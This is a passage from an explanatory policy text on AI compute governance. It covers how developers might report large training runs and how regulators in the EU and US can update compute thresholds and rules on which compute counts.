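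Erben and colleagues recommend more modest documentation, covering the cluster used in each phase, its running time and utilisation, the model's design and the method of calculation. They would accept averages instead of a log for every chip, because in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs some part fails about every 30 minutes. They also recommend that developers report when they commit the chips, when training ends and when the model is final. For the example facility, the regulator would learn from the first report of a run of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP some weeks before it began, and the later reports would replace the assumed 40% utilisation with a measured figure.

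### How can lawmakers keep definitions up to date?

The answer depends on which kind of legal text contains the definition. The EU put its threshold in the AI Act but let the European Commission change it by delegated act, which doesn't require Parliament to pass a new law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends this kind of power because algorithms improve quickly. The Commission has even more freedom over what counts as training, because it explains this in guidelines. The Joint Research Centre (2025) reports that its pool of outside experts contributed to the guidelines.

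Changing which compute counts can matter as much as changing the threshold. If the Commission stopped counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data, some models near the threshold would fall below it, even if the Act kept the figure at 10^25 FLOP. Companies therefore have to follow changes to both the Act and the Commission's guidance on what to count.

American export officials can act even faster. They have changed the main test for chips four times since 2022, once by sending a letter to Nvidia. This let them respond to new products but gave exporters little time to plan. Executive orders can also be issued and revoked quickly, and the power to update the 2023 order's cluster threshold ended when the order was revoked.

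The energy law is much harder to update, because Congress would have to amend it to change the 20-megawatt threshold. However, a limit in megawatts needs updating less often than one in FLOP.

Casper and colleagues want regulators to review thresholds and accounting standards every three to six months. Erben and colleagues also favour frequent reviews, but note that training runs typically take two to six months, so the threshold could change during one. They suggest publishing a non-binding range for future thresholds, setting a minimum period between changes and keeping an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs. Regulators could also apply whichever threshold was in force when a run began. The owner of the example facility would then know from the first day which threshold applied to its 90-day run.
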